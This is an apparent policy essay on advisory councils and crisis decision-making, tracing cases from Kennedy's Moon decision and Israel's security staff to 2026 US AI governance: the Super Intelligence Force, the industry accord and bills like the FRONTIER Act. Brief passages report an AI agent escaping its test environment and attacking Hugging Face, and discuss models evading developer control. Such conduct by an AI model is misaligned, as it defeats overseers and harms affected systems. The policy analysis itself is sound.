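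Johnson worked fast and mostly outside formal council meetings. He consulted officials from NASA and the Defense Department, senior officers, the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun and three businessmen he trusted. On 28 April he reported that, with a strong effort, the United States might land people on the Moon by 1966 or 1967. Von Braun explained the reasoning in a letter the next day. A landing would need a rocket about ten times as powerful as the Soviet Union's current ones, so both countries would have to build something new. In a shorter race, such as putting a small laboratory into orbit, the Soviet lead in rockets would have been a bigger advantage.

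James Webb, the head of NASA, and Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, signed the decisive paper. A few of their officials, with help from the budget office, drafted it at the Pentagon over the weekend of 6 and 7 May, just after Alan Shepard became the first American in space. It recommended landing people on the Moon before the end of the decade and defended the project mainly as a matter of national prestige. Johnson passed it to Kennedy unchanged on 8 May. On 25 May Kennedy asked Congress to commit to the landing and to provide $531 million more in the coming year and an estimated $7 billion to $9 billion over the following five years.

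The council did serve as a channel in some ways. Vice presidents normally have few duties of their own, but chairing the council gave Johnson a reason to be in charge, and its executive secretary, Edward Welsh, helped him with the work. The process also met one of the council's legal purposes, because the joint report committed the Defense Department to a large program under civilian leadership. The two agencies had competed over space, and McNamara's signature made it harder for the military to resist the program.

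But the council did little as a committee. Its members did not meet to compare the Moon landing with other uses of the money. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, had criticized NASA's rush to put a man into orbit in a report that January, and a formal debate might have given such doubts more attention. But Kennedy had asked what the United States could win, so anyone arguing about scientific value would first have had to dispute his question. Kennedy could have given Johnson the same task without a council. The law probably made it easier to choose Johnson, but it did not determine the procedure or the answer.

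### What Israel's 2008 law secured

Benjamin Netanyahu's government established Israel's National Security Council by cabinet decision in 1999. Prime ministers often ignored it and relied instead on their military secretaries and the army's planners. After the 2006 war in Lebanon, a commission led by the retired judge Eliyahu Winograd criticized how the government had gone to war, including its failure to examine alternatives properly. In 2008 the Knesset, Israel's parliament, passed a law that gave the council a statutory basis and called it the National Security Staff.

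The law made the staff responsible for preparing discussions on foreign and security policy in the cabinet and its committees, presenting alternatives, following up on decisions, and assessing the country's situation. It dealt with several weaknesses of earlier councils by specifying the work in much more detail than the American act of 1947 and by placing the head of the staff directly under the prime minister.

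The first serious test came in May 2010, when Israeli forces stopped a flotilla sailing from Turkey to Gaza and killed nine activists on one of the ships. In 2012 the State Comptroller, Israel's public auditor, reported that Netanyahu had not used orderly staff work to prepare the decision. He had discussed the flotilla with individual ministers, sometimes without records, and then held a hurried meeting of an informal group of seven ministers. The National Security Staff had not prepared that meeting properly. The comptroller also found that the government had not fully carried out the 2008 law.

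A second report, in 2017, examined the 2014 war in Gaza. It concluded that ministers in the security cabinet, the committee legally responsible for such decisions, had not been told enough about Hamas's attack tunnels and had not seriously discussed diplomatic alternatives before the war. Netanyahu rejected the criticism and said he had kept ministers informed. But the two reports describe a similar problem under different defense ministers and heads of the staff, so it is hard to blame one official.

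The Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 was the kind of shock the staff was supposed to help the government anticipate. A few days earlier, the staff's head, Tzachi Hanegbi, had said publicly that Hamas was restrained. A week after the attack, he admitted that he and others who made such assessments had been wrong. The law required the staff to produce assessments, but the staff still depended heavily on the army and the intelligence services for facts, and it made the same mistake they did.

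Within days, the government changed how it made decisions. Benny Gantz, an opposition leader and former army chief of staff, agreed on 11 October to join an emergency government if a small cabinet ran the war. The voting members of this war cabinet were Netanyahu, Gantz and the defense minister, Yoav Gallant. The 2008 law did not provide for it. Gantz wanted influence over the war without having to argue with the whole coalition, and Netanyahu wanted broader public support. The larger security cabinet kept its legal authority, and the full government voted on the November 2023 hostage agreement. When Gantz left in June 2024, Netanyahu dissolved the war cabinet and returned to consulting a smaller circle.

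The 2008 law did secure an office, a budget and a head whose job existed whether or not the prime minister liked him. It also listed what the staff should do, so the comptroller's auditors could show precisely where practice fell short. That was impossible when the council rested on a cabinet decision that named few duties. The benefit is modest, because the reports came years after the decisions and a prime minister could dispute them and carry on.

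### What the failures have in common

Each leader could decide whom else to ask. Truman added a committee of three, created a new office and kept the scientists from seeing the military's reply. Kennedy wrote to one man, and Netanyahu made an agreement with a political rival. As with the National Security Council, leaders could act without waiting for advice from the advisers the law had created. The planners of the Department of Homeland Security also bypassed a standing council.

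Two of the bodies also lacked information that only the armed forces had. The Atomic Energy Commission's staff had to guess at the military value of a bomb they might be told to build, and Israel's National Security Staff relied on intelligence that was wrong. A law could give such a body the right to see military plans and raw intelligence, but the body would still need enough experts of its own to question them.

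The type of crisis also mattered, because lawmakers usually designed these bodies with the last emergency in mind. The mobilization board expected another world war but faced a limited one. The General Advisory Committee could assess a weapon's physics, but by late 1949 the argument was mainly about Soviet intentions. The Space Council is a partial exception, since Gagarin's flight closely resembled the shock that had led to its creation. It also benefited most from its legal position.

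These four cases can't show how often standing bodies fail, because people remember them partly for something dramatic that a president or prime minister did. When departments simply carry out a plan that a standing body has written, the events are less memorable.

In 1911 the Committee of Imperial Defence, a standing body of British ministers and military officers, set up a subcommittee to work out what every department would have to do at the outbreak of war. Its officials compiled a "War Book" listing the telegrams to send, the ships to detain, the cables to censor and the railways to take over, and wrote many of the necessary orders in advance. Departments followed the book when the government began precautionary measures on 29 July 1914, and moved to its next stage when Britain declared war on 4 August. By most accounts, the preparations worked smoothly. The committee had no act of Parliament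 behind it, so its success did not come from legal status. Departments knew what to do because Maurice Hankey, the committee's secretary, had spent years getting them to write and update their own chapters.

On 5 August the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, called together a group of ministers and generals with no fixed membership to discuss how Britain should fight, which the War Book did not cover. The army's planners had spent years preparing to send six divisions to France, but the group still debated where in Europe to send the army and how much of it to keep at home. The government sent four divisions at first.

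## Who has written American AI policy so far?

White House officials and government departments wrote most of the main American documents on AI. Congress contributed through a temporary commission, which drafted some provisions that became law. The permanent advisory committee that Congress created in 2021 wrote none of the main documents. In October 2026 Donald Trump gave the next stage of the work to an ad hoc group, the Super Intelligence Force. One of its first steps was to ask a standing council to study the risks.

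### A commission that drafted legislation

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the annual defense act of August 2018. Leaders of congressional committees chose twelve of the fifteen members, and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose the rest. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. Its final report, published in March 2021, was more than 700 pages long and included draft legislation, so members of Congress could put its recommendations directly into bills.

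The commission also sent Congress recommendations while it was still working, in time for the yearly defense acts. The act that became law in January 2021 included several of them, such as a task force to plan shared computing power for AI researchers. The commission later called for federal money for chip factories, which Congress approved in 2022, although chipmakers and many politicians had also wanted it. Any single figure for how much of the commission's draft legislation passed would be misleading, because Congress rewrote some provisions and might have passed others anyway.

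The commission had less success in reorganizing the White House. It proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council, chaired by the vice president, to coordinate technology policy across the government, but Congress did not create one.

Judging by Jordan Tama's findings on advisory panels, the commission was likely to have even less influence than it did, because it did not respond to a crisis, Congress rather than the president created it, and its mandate was broad. It probably had more influence than expected because many of the committee leaders who chose its members also wrote the annual defense act.

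The same law of January 2021 created the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts that advises the president. CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* shows that the committee remains in the U.S. Code. But the law gave it no role in clearing drafts, and presidents could write AI policy without consulting it.

### From export controls to the AI Action Plan

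Four documents set most of the federal government's direction on AI between 2022 and 2025.

| Document | Who did most of the drafting | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls, October 2022 | The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, with NSC staff | The basic controls outlasted the change of president, with many revisions |
| Executive order on AI, October 2023 | White House staff | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
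| National security memorandum on AI, October 2024 | NSC staff, working with the departments | Trump rescinded it in June 2026 |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | The White House science office, with Trump's AI adviser and national security adviser | Departments are carrying out parts of it, and other parts depend on Congress |

The export controls restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Commerce Department issued them, but by most accounts the NSC staff under Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, played a large part in designing them. Three weeks before the controls came out, Sullivan said in a speech that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in such technologies. The AI commission had recommended tighter limits on exports of chipmaking equipment, and one of its members, Jason Matheny, had worked on technology policy at the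 White House until that summer. Some of the commission's influence may therefore have come through people who moved into government.

Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, oversaw the 2023 executive order, and Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, was one of its main drafters. In December 2023, Politico reported that researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank led by then by Matheny, had helped with the requirement that companies tell the government about their most powerful models. It is unclear how much of the wording came from RAND. The order based the requirement on the Defense Production Act, a mobilization law from the Korean War.

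The drafting of the 2024 memorandum came closest to what people expect of a national security council. In his 2023 order, Biden told Sullivan and Reed to run an interagency process and deliver a draft within 270 days, by late July 2024. He signed the memorandum on 24 October, three months after the draft was due, and left office the following January.

Trump gave three advisers 180 days to produce the AI Action Plan: Michael Kratsios, his science adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and the national security adviser. Dean Ball, who worked for Kratsios, was the main staff drafter and left the government soon after the plan came out. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026), the charter for a January hearing with Kratsios, explains that members wanted to use the discussion when they renewed the 2020 law that established the advisory committee.

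Whether a policy survived depended more on its legal basis than on who drafted it. The 2023 order lasted less than fifteen months and the 2024 memorandum less than twenty, because a new president can withdraw either with a signature. The export controls are harder to drop all at once because they are detailed regulations under an act of Congress, run by a department's permanent staff. A president can still loosen them. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip the controls had blocked.

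### Two documents in June 2026

On 2 June Trump signed the executive order "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". According to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026), the text was nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May. Its drafters had settled almost all the wording, then, at least eleven days before Trump signed it. Departments may have changed the draft before it leaked. The leak gave critics time to respond, but they seem to have had little effect on the final text.

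The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* left much of the detailed work to departments. It gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days for work on the secure release of "frontier" (the most advanced) models. The Defense Department was to act through the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency. They had to consult several White House officials, including the chief of staff. The order gave the budget office and the federal personnel office smaller jobs on grants and hiring.

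Three days later Trump signed a memorandum on AI for the military and intelligence agencies, according to CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. Particle.news' *Trump Orders Rapid AI Integration Across U.S. Military and Intelligence* reports that it rescinded Biden's 2024 memorandum. Here too, some of the most important drafting came afterwards. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and required him to review it every year. So the Pentagon, rather than the NSC, was to write the detailed policy on when a weapon may act without a person.

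### An accord without a named author

On 29 September the White House released two more documents, an agreement with AI companies and an executive order on terminology. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance spoke that day in favor of working with the companies instead of regulating them.

Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX, signed the voluntary agreement, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, and the administration was considering whether to give the agreement legal force. Trump posted the text himself. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* quotes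 from it a promise to work to ensure that AI tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" but does not name a drafter.

The Accord's design is one clue to its author. American companies already handle their financial accounts this way. Managers run internal controls, an outside firm audits them and a board committee reviews the results. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, enforced those rules as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. Hindustan Times reported that he has pointed to the commission's approach to risk as a model for AI. It is therefore plausible that he helped shape the Accord, but any corporate lawyer would know the same system, including those at the companies that signed.

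The companies could refuse to sign the document, whoever wrote the first draft. This gave them something like the power that departments have in interagency clearance, and more than the laboratories had over the 2023 order, which Biden could sign without their consent.

Trump's executive order tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in letters, websites, reports and other documents that are not statutes, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). The Tribune's *Trump forms Super Intelligence Force to cement US dominance in next-gen AI* reports that the order uses the definition of AI already in Title 15 of the U.S. Code for now, and gives the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new one to Congress. The existing definition comes from the 2020 AI act, so Trump needs Congress to change it.

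### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Force on his social media site on 4 October. RedState's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026) reproduces the post, which names four leaders:

- Clayton, the director of national intelligence.
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law.
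- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.
- Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management.

They report to the president and to Susie Wiles, his chief of staff. Trump assigned the Force to coordinate the federal government's efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI, as well as the government's dealings with consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. The post sets no deadline and mentions no budget, staff or legal powers.

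Press accounts list more members than the four leaders Trump named in his post. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds Vance and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, adds the defense secretary and Sacks as well. Hindustan Times lists Sacks and Condoleezza Rice as outside participants. These reports don't necessarily contradict the post, because the others may be ordinary members.

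None of the accounts lists Marco Rubio, who is both secretary of state and national security adviser, as a member, although three of the reported members (Vance, Bessent and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth) sit on the National Security Council (NSC). The Force also does not report through Rubio's council staff. In this respect it resembles the five aides who planned the Department of Homeland Security for George W. Bush's chief of staff, though Trump has announced his group publicly and reportedly included cabinet secretaries. One innocent explanation is that the NSC was not designed to deal with consumer groups or churches. Another is that its staff is now much smaller.

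The White House had not published details of the Super Intelligence Force's powers, and the *Wall Street Journal* and Politico reported from a copy of its charter, according to UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*, which relays the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. The group has 120 days to write a report for Trump and Wiles, which makes it due on 1 February 2027 if the period began on the day of the announcement.

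By these accounts, the Force's task under its charter is to examine biological threats and risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, water and the emergency services. The report should also cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. The Force may consider a system of automatic alerts and a law requiring AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around their models' safeguards. STL.News, citing Reuters, adds that the Force will look at how the government could respond better with its existing authority.

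ExecutiveGov is probably mistaken in writing that the executive order of 29 September directed the Force's formation. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the order as a change of terminology, and Trump's post announcing the Force five days later did not mention an order. The difference matters because an executive order is a published legal document that courts and Congress can read. If the Force rests on a post and an unpublished charter, it is harder for outsiders to say what it may do.

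### The Force hands work to a standing council

The Force first met in mid-October. According to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), it reportedly adopted its charter and asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) to study three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses; and control of AI models and accountability for them.

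Here the temporary group gave part of its study to a standing council, whereas in 1950 Truman took a study away from a standing council's staff and gave it to a temporary group. The group had good reason to want help, because none of the four leaders is an AI researcher. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* describes three of them as lawyers by career or training before they took their present jobs, and the fourth, Kupor, also has a law degree and helped to build a large venture capital firm.

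Trump established PCAST in its present form in January 2025. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) capped it at 24 members and made Kratsios and Sacks its co-chairs by virtue of their posts. *Trump recruits tech titans for AI advisory council* reports that its members include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sergey Brin, a founder of Google. All three companies signed the Accord. These members know the technology and what tests would cost, but they would also have to follow any accountability rules the council proposes.

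If the Force publishes its report and PCAST publishes its study, readers can compare them. Passages in the report that repeat the study would show that PCAST had done some of the drafting, and differences would show where the Force had rejected its advice.

Kupor described some of the options on television on 12 October. According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while the government could still check their findings and bring enforcement cases. He said the government was not "just going to sit around and wait" for companies to vouch for themselves. He also opposed a broad slowdown, arguing that rival countries would carry on. He made these comments within days of the first meeting, well before PCAST could have finished a study, so at least one of the leaders already had a fairly definite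 idea of the answer.

On 12 November members discussed how to get banks, energy companies and other critical businesses to report attacks that use AI. This had become urgent after an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face that summer. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* says Michael described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. Members also discussed how companies could disclose weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. CNA notes that a 2015 law already protects some sharing of information about digital threats, but it was due to expire in December. The Force could recommend that Congress extend it.

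The clearest result so far came on 3 December, when members of the Force met the companies that had signed the Accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates that the White House announced:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a process for its internal controls.
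- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

The test is whether a body changed an option, a text, a cost, a date or a decision, and the Force has changed some dates. The second deadline falls one day before the Force's report is due, so the Force could report which companies had met their promises, though it would have little time to check. The commitments are still voluntary, and the wording on board committees is weaker than the rest because companies only "aim" to hold those meetings. The public account comes from the White House and does not show whether officials or companies proposed the dates.

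### A counterpart at the Justice Department

Attorney General Todd Blanche created a Super Intelligence Task Force inside the Justice Department in a memorandum dated 13 October, nine days after Trump announced the federal group. The department made it public on 5 November. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), Blanche said it would "facilitate our partnership" with Clayton.

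The two bodies have confusingly similar names but different jobs. The federal Force coordinates policy across the government, while the Justice Department's group coordinates investigations and lawsuits within one department. National Law Review lists six functions from the memorandum:

- organizing the department's criminal and civil enforcement on AI;
- preventing its offices from getting in each other's way on the same case;
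- recommending which threats to pursue first;
- acting as the main contact with the Super Intelligence Force;
- taking over the work of an earlier AI task force and coordinating civil lawsuits that the department brings;
- writing guidance on prosecutions and company compliance, and advising on legislative or regulatory proposals.

Two senior officials, Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, run the group for Blanche. The FBI, the National Security Division and six other parts of the department each send a representative. ExecutiveGov reports that the group has also taken over the staff and open matters of the earlier task force, which Blanche's predecessor, Pam Bondi, announced in January. The task force was meant to challenge state AI laws, so the new group now handles part of the federal government's conflict with the states as well as fighting crime.

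When the group asks, prosecutors should notify it of AI cases when they open an investigation and again before they bring charges or settle, except in an emergency. National Law Review finds no separate approval requirement but expects this step to slow investigations and give defense lawyers another office to approach. According to ExecutiveGov, the memorandum says the process should not delay cases. Both could be right, since prosecutors who only have to give notice may still have to wait for a reply.

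The Justice Department's group makes the federal Force more useful, because Clayton now has an office to send requests to. The department can also use the group to prepare objections. If the Force proposes requiring laboratories to report breaches, the officials who act as its contact will also advise on whether the law would burden innovation. Small drafting groups often become part of ordinary interagency bargaining in this way.

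It may also help the Force to last. The 120 days apply only to the report, and Trump's post gave no end date for the Force. Departments that create offices to work with it will have a reason to keep the Force. The special committee on the hydrogen bomb became a regular channel for nuclear questions in much the same way.

### Coordination without clear authority

The case for the Force is that too many offices handled parts of AI policy and no single official had to coordinate them. The two June documents alone assigned tasks to the Treasury, the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the intelligence director, the budget office and the personnel office. Congress had also added a Pentagon steering committee under the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and its duties include formulating AI policy, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial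 Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*. After one serious breach, a company might have to deal with several of these offices, each with its own definition of an incident.

The leaders' agencies help explain why they were chosen. Kupor is a less odd choice to help run AI policy than he seems, because the June order had given his office a hiring program for cybersecurity specialists. Clayton and Michael come from agencies with duties under the June memorandum, and Ferguson's agency can take companies to court. The leaders report to the chief of staff, so they can also ask her to settle a dispute between departments without waiting for a council meeting.

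Critics doubt that the initiative amounts to a policy. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, told CNN that it lacked a durable strategy backed by congressional authority. Josh Gottheimer, another Democrat, questioned whether it would produce real protections or only publicity. Several influential Republican senators had not heard of the plans before the announcement, according to a Politico report relayed by UA.News.

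The lack of a known budget matters less for writing a report, because four officials can borrow enough people from their agencies to do that in 120 days. But checking the work of outside auditors at six companies, year after year, would take permanent staff and a legal right to see the companies' records. All four leaders also have other jobs, and Clayton had been director of national intelligence for only two months when he took this one.

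The Force can draw on the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department to enforce existing laws, but those powers belong to the agencies. A leader of the Force who wants a department to act against its own judgment must persuade it or appeal to Wiles or Trump. Tom Ridge's homeland security office and Truman's mobilization board had similar problems.

Requiring laboratories to report breaches would be the hardest part of the charter to carry out without new legislation. The Force's report is due about a month after a new Congress convenes, and Engadget wrote after the November elections that Democrats had won majorities. Democrats may well want stricter rules than Trump does. The administration could draft a bill without consulting them, as the Bush aides drafted the homeland security bill, but it could not pass the bill without them.

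## Would a statutory AI council shape policy in a crisis?

A council that could only advise the president would probably do little in the first hours of an AI crisis. It could do more in the following weeks, when officials write plans, but mainly if Congress also gave it information from AI companies or tied its findings to a legal power. The Technology Competitiveness Council, the best-known American proposal of this kind, would have had neither. The main bills of 2026 instead give specific officials the power to restrict AI models.

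### The council in the 2022 bill

According to the defense reporter Albon, two Republicans and two Democrats introduced a bill in June 2022 to create the council that the National Security Commission on AI had proposed. *H.R. 8027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2022) would have had the vice president chair the council and set its agenda. Fifteen other officials would have had seats: the heads of seven departments, five presidential assistants, the budget director, the trade representative and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The vice president could have added more members. One of the five assistants, in a new post for "technology competitiveness", would have run the council's staff.

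The council's main product would have been a National Technology Strategy, due within a year of the law's enactment and annually after that. The 1947 act did not clearly give the National Security Council (NSC) a similar drafting job. The technology council would also have advised the president, coordinated the departments' technology policies and worked with the budget office to match spending to the strategy.

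All of this suited a long competition with other countries better than an emergency. The bill never mentions artificial intelligence by name, and the nine subjects that the strategy had to cover did not include an accident or attack involving an AI system. Agency heads had to give the council whatever information its chair requested, but companies did not. On matters that mainly concerned national security, the council had to act consistently with the NSC's responsibilities, so in a serious crisis the NSC could have claimed the lead.

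LegiScan's *US HB8027* (2022) lists the bill as dead, with no action after its referral to the House science committee. Its lead sponsor, Don Bacon, later tried to add the council to the annual defense bill through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 117-54* (2022), but Congress did not create it.

### Power for one official

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

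The bill defines a "frontier" model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve help with a weapon that is not publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user.

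The secretary would act in stages:

1. A *provisional order* needs only a preliminary determination. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too imminent. The order lapses after 45 days at most.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The secretary must rule within 30 days of the request and has to show that the evidence supports the order.
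3. A *final order* needs a written finding with facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.

Congressional committees would receive each order within three days. A federal court in Washington could review final orders, but the bill would mostly keep courts from reviewing a provisional order before the final one.

The secretary would have to consult a new under secretary for AI security but could act without that official's agreement. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, no other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds. A president who wanted a restriction would therefore have to work through the secretary. But because the bill provides only that the secretary "may" issue an order, and presidents choose their secretaries, the power would probably go unused if the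 president opposed restrictions.

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes a different weakness. The bill supports the complaint in the post's title, because it introduces the under secretary in a list of definitions, and none of the nine sections in the sponsors' summary sets up an office, a staff or a general budget. The under secretary might have too few staff to use the position's powers, whereas the 2022 council would have had staff but no power. The post also notes that the under secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, those models could fall outside the law.

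Other bills would give similar powers to different officials. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep a technical means of shutting down their systems and would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. If Congress passed both bills, two secretaries could claim to be in charge of the same emergency.

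### A new department or a larger testing office

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would submit plans to the department before developing advanced systems and get its approval before releasing them. A new board would give the department scientific and technical advice.

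The bill would also ban superintelligence permanently. According to a summary by its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would pause development of the most advanced systems until the department had written its rules. The Los Angeles Times reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

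Companies can usually keep operating while a new regulator writes its rules. In this case, every month of delay would prolong the pause, so companies would have a strong reason to help the department open quickly and to press it for early approvals. The department would also need experienced staff as soon as it opened.

*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes enlarging the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department office that tests AI models. CAISI had about $10 million a year in mid-2025. The proposal would give it $67 million to $155 million, 80 to 150 technical staff, and secure computers. It would also make CAISI's director, by law, the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council. The director could call emergency meetings of the council's Deputies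 or Principals Committee.

That authority would let a technical official force a warning onto the agenda, which the director of an office inside a department normally cannot do. But those two committees currently exist under a presidential memorandum. A president who disliked the arrangement could stop using them and discuss the problem elsewhere.

Congress has considered a more modest June draft that would have put CAISI into law under a director appointed by the secretary of commerce, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). OpenAI also proposed a stronger CAISI that month. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that companies would have to submit their models for evaluation but could release them whatever the result, and also if CAISI missed its deadline. An understaffed office would therefore have very little influence over releases.

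| Proposal | Required information from companies | Could it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Technology Competitiveness Council | None | No, it could only advise |
| FRONTIER Act | Incident reports, audits and risk assessments | Yes, through the commerce secretary |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Plans before development | Yes, by refusing approval |
| Enlarged CAISI | Voluntary at first, with possible later powers | No, but its director could call NSC meetings |
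| OpenAI's version of CAISI | Models for evaluation before release | No |

### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, taking at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That improves the chances of some AI law, but none of these proposals had passed by early December. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress convenes in January will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

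Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. The new version would override only less strict state laws, require companies to report more incidents, and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

A presidential veto is the main obstacle. Overriding one takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. With 259 and 56 seats, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The Sanders–Casar bill seems very unlikely to get them. A law on reporting incidents has a better chance, because it would restrict companies less and the Super Intelligence Force is also considering one.

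The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on 4 December about what a final bill should contain. It lists safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and transparency rules as the leading ideas, but not a presidential AI council.

Congress has not settled how to organize itself on AI either. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected next speaker, had not ruled out a special House committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to use its members' contacts in industry and intelligence to quickly assess the causes of AI incidents. A caucus cannot compel companies to produce documents, so it will depend on their willingness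 to talk. Still, it could give Congress useful information while committees dispute which of them should hold a hearing.

### What Congress can require and what it can't

Congress can create a council, fund its staff and choose which officials belong to it. It can also order agencies and companies to supply information, and set deadlines for reports. But it can't make a president attend a meeting, believe a briefing or agree with a recommendation. The Constitution lets the president demand written opinions from department heads, but he doesn't have to follow their advice and can consult anyone else.

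A statute can make advice a condition for using a power. Under a 1962 trade law, the president can restrict imports on national security grounds only after the commerce secretary has investigated and found a threat, though the president may disagree with the finding. Congress could similarly require a council's written assessment before anyone restricts an AI model for more than a few weeks.

Congress can also make a president explain why he rejected advice. Under a 1974 law, the International Trade Commission recommends ways to help industries hurt by a surge of imports. If the president chooses something else, he has to tell Congress why. Congress could apply the same rule to an AI council's recommendations. This would not help much on the day of an attack, but officials might take a warning more seriously if they knew they would later have to justify rejecting it.

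The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States comes closest to a council with real power. Gerald Ford created it by executive order in 1975, and Congress gave it a statutory basis in 2007. Its members come from several departments, and the treasury secretary chairs it. It can demand information about a foreign purchase of an American company, suspend the deal during its review and impose conditions. Only the president can block a deal outright, and he has 15 days to decide after the committee finishes its investigation.

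An AI council on this model could order a laboratory to hand over its records and suspend a test while the president decided what to do. None of the bills described above would give a council these powers. The comparison is also limited because the investment committee can usually pause a deal, while an AI agent that has already escaped could keep acting during a 45-day review.

All these requirements depend on someone enforcing them. Presidents usually keep their advisers' papers confidential, so Congress may not learn that a council gave a warning. The FRONTIER Act partly solves this by requiring the secretary to send Congress any technical assessment that supports an emergency order. But the requirement doesn't apply if the secretary decides against an order, which is when Congress would most want to see the assessment.

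### The case for a council

The best argument for a standing council is that some preparations take too long to start during a crisis. Khan notes that the government has secure computers, weapons expertise and classified intelligence that AI companies lack. But using them to test a model requires security clearances, data-sharing agreements and procedures between agencies, and she finds that these do not exist in usable form. A council of department heads could negotiate them in advance, while a group formed after an attack would first have to establish who was allowed to see which information.

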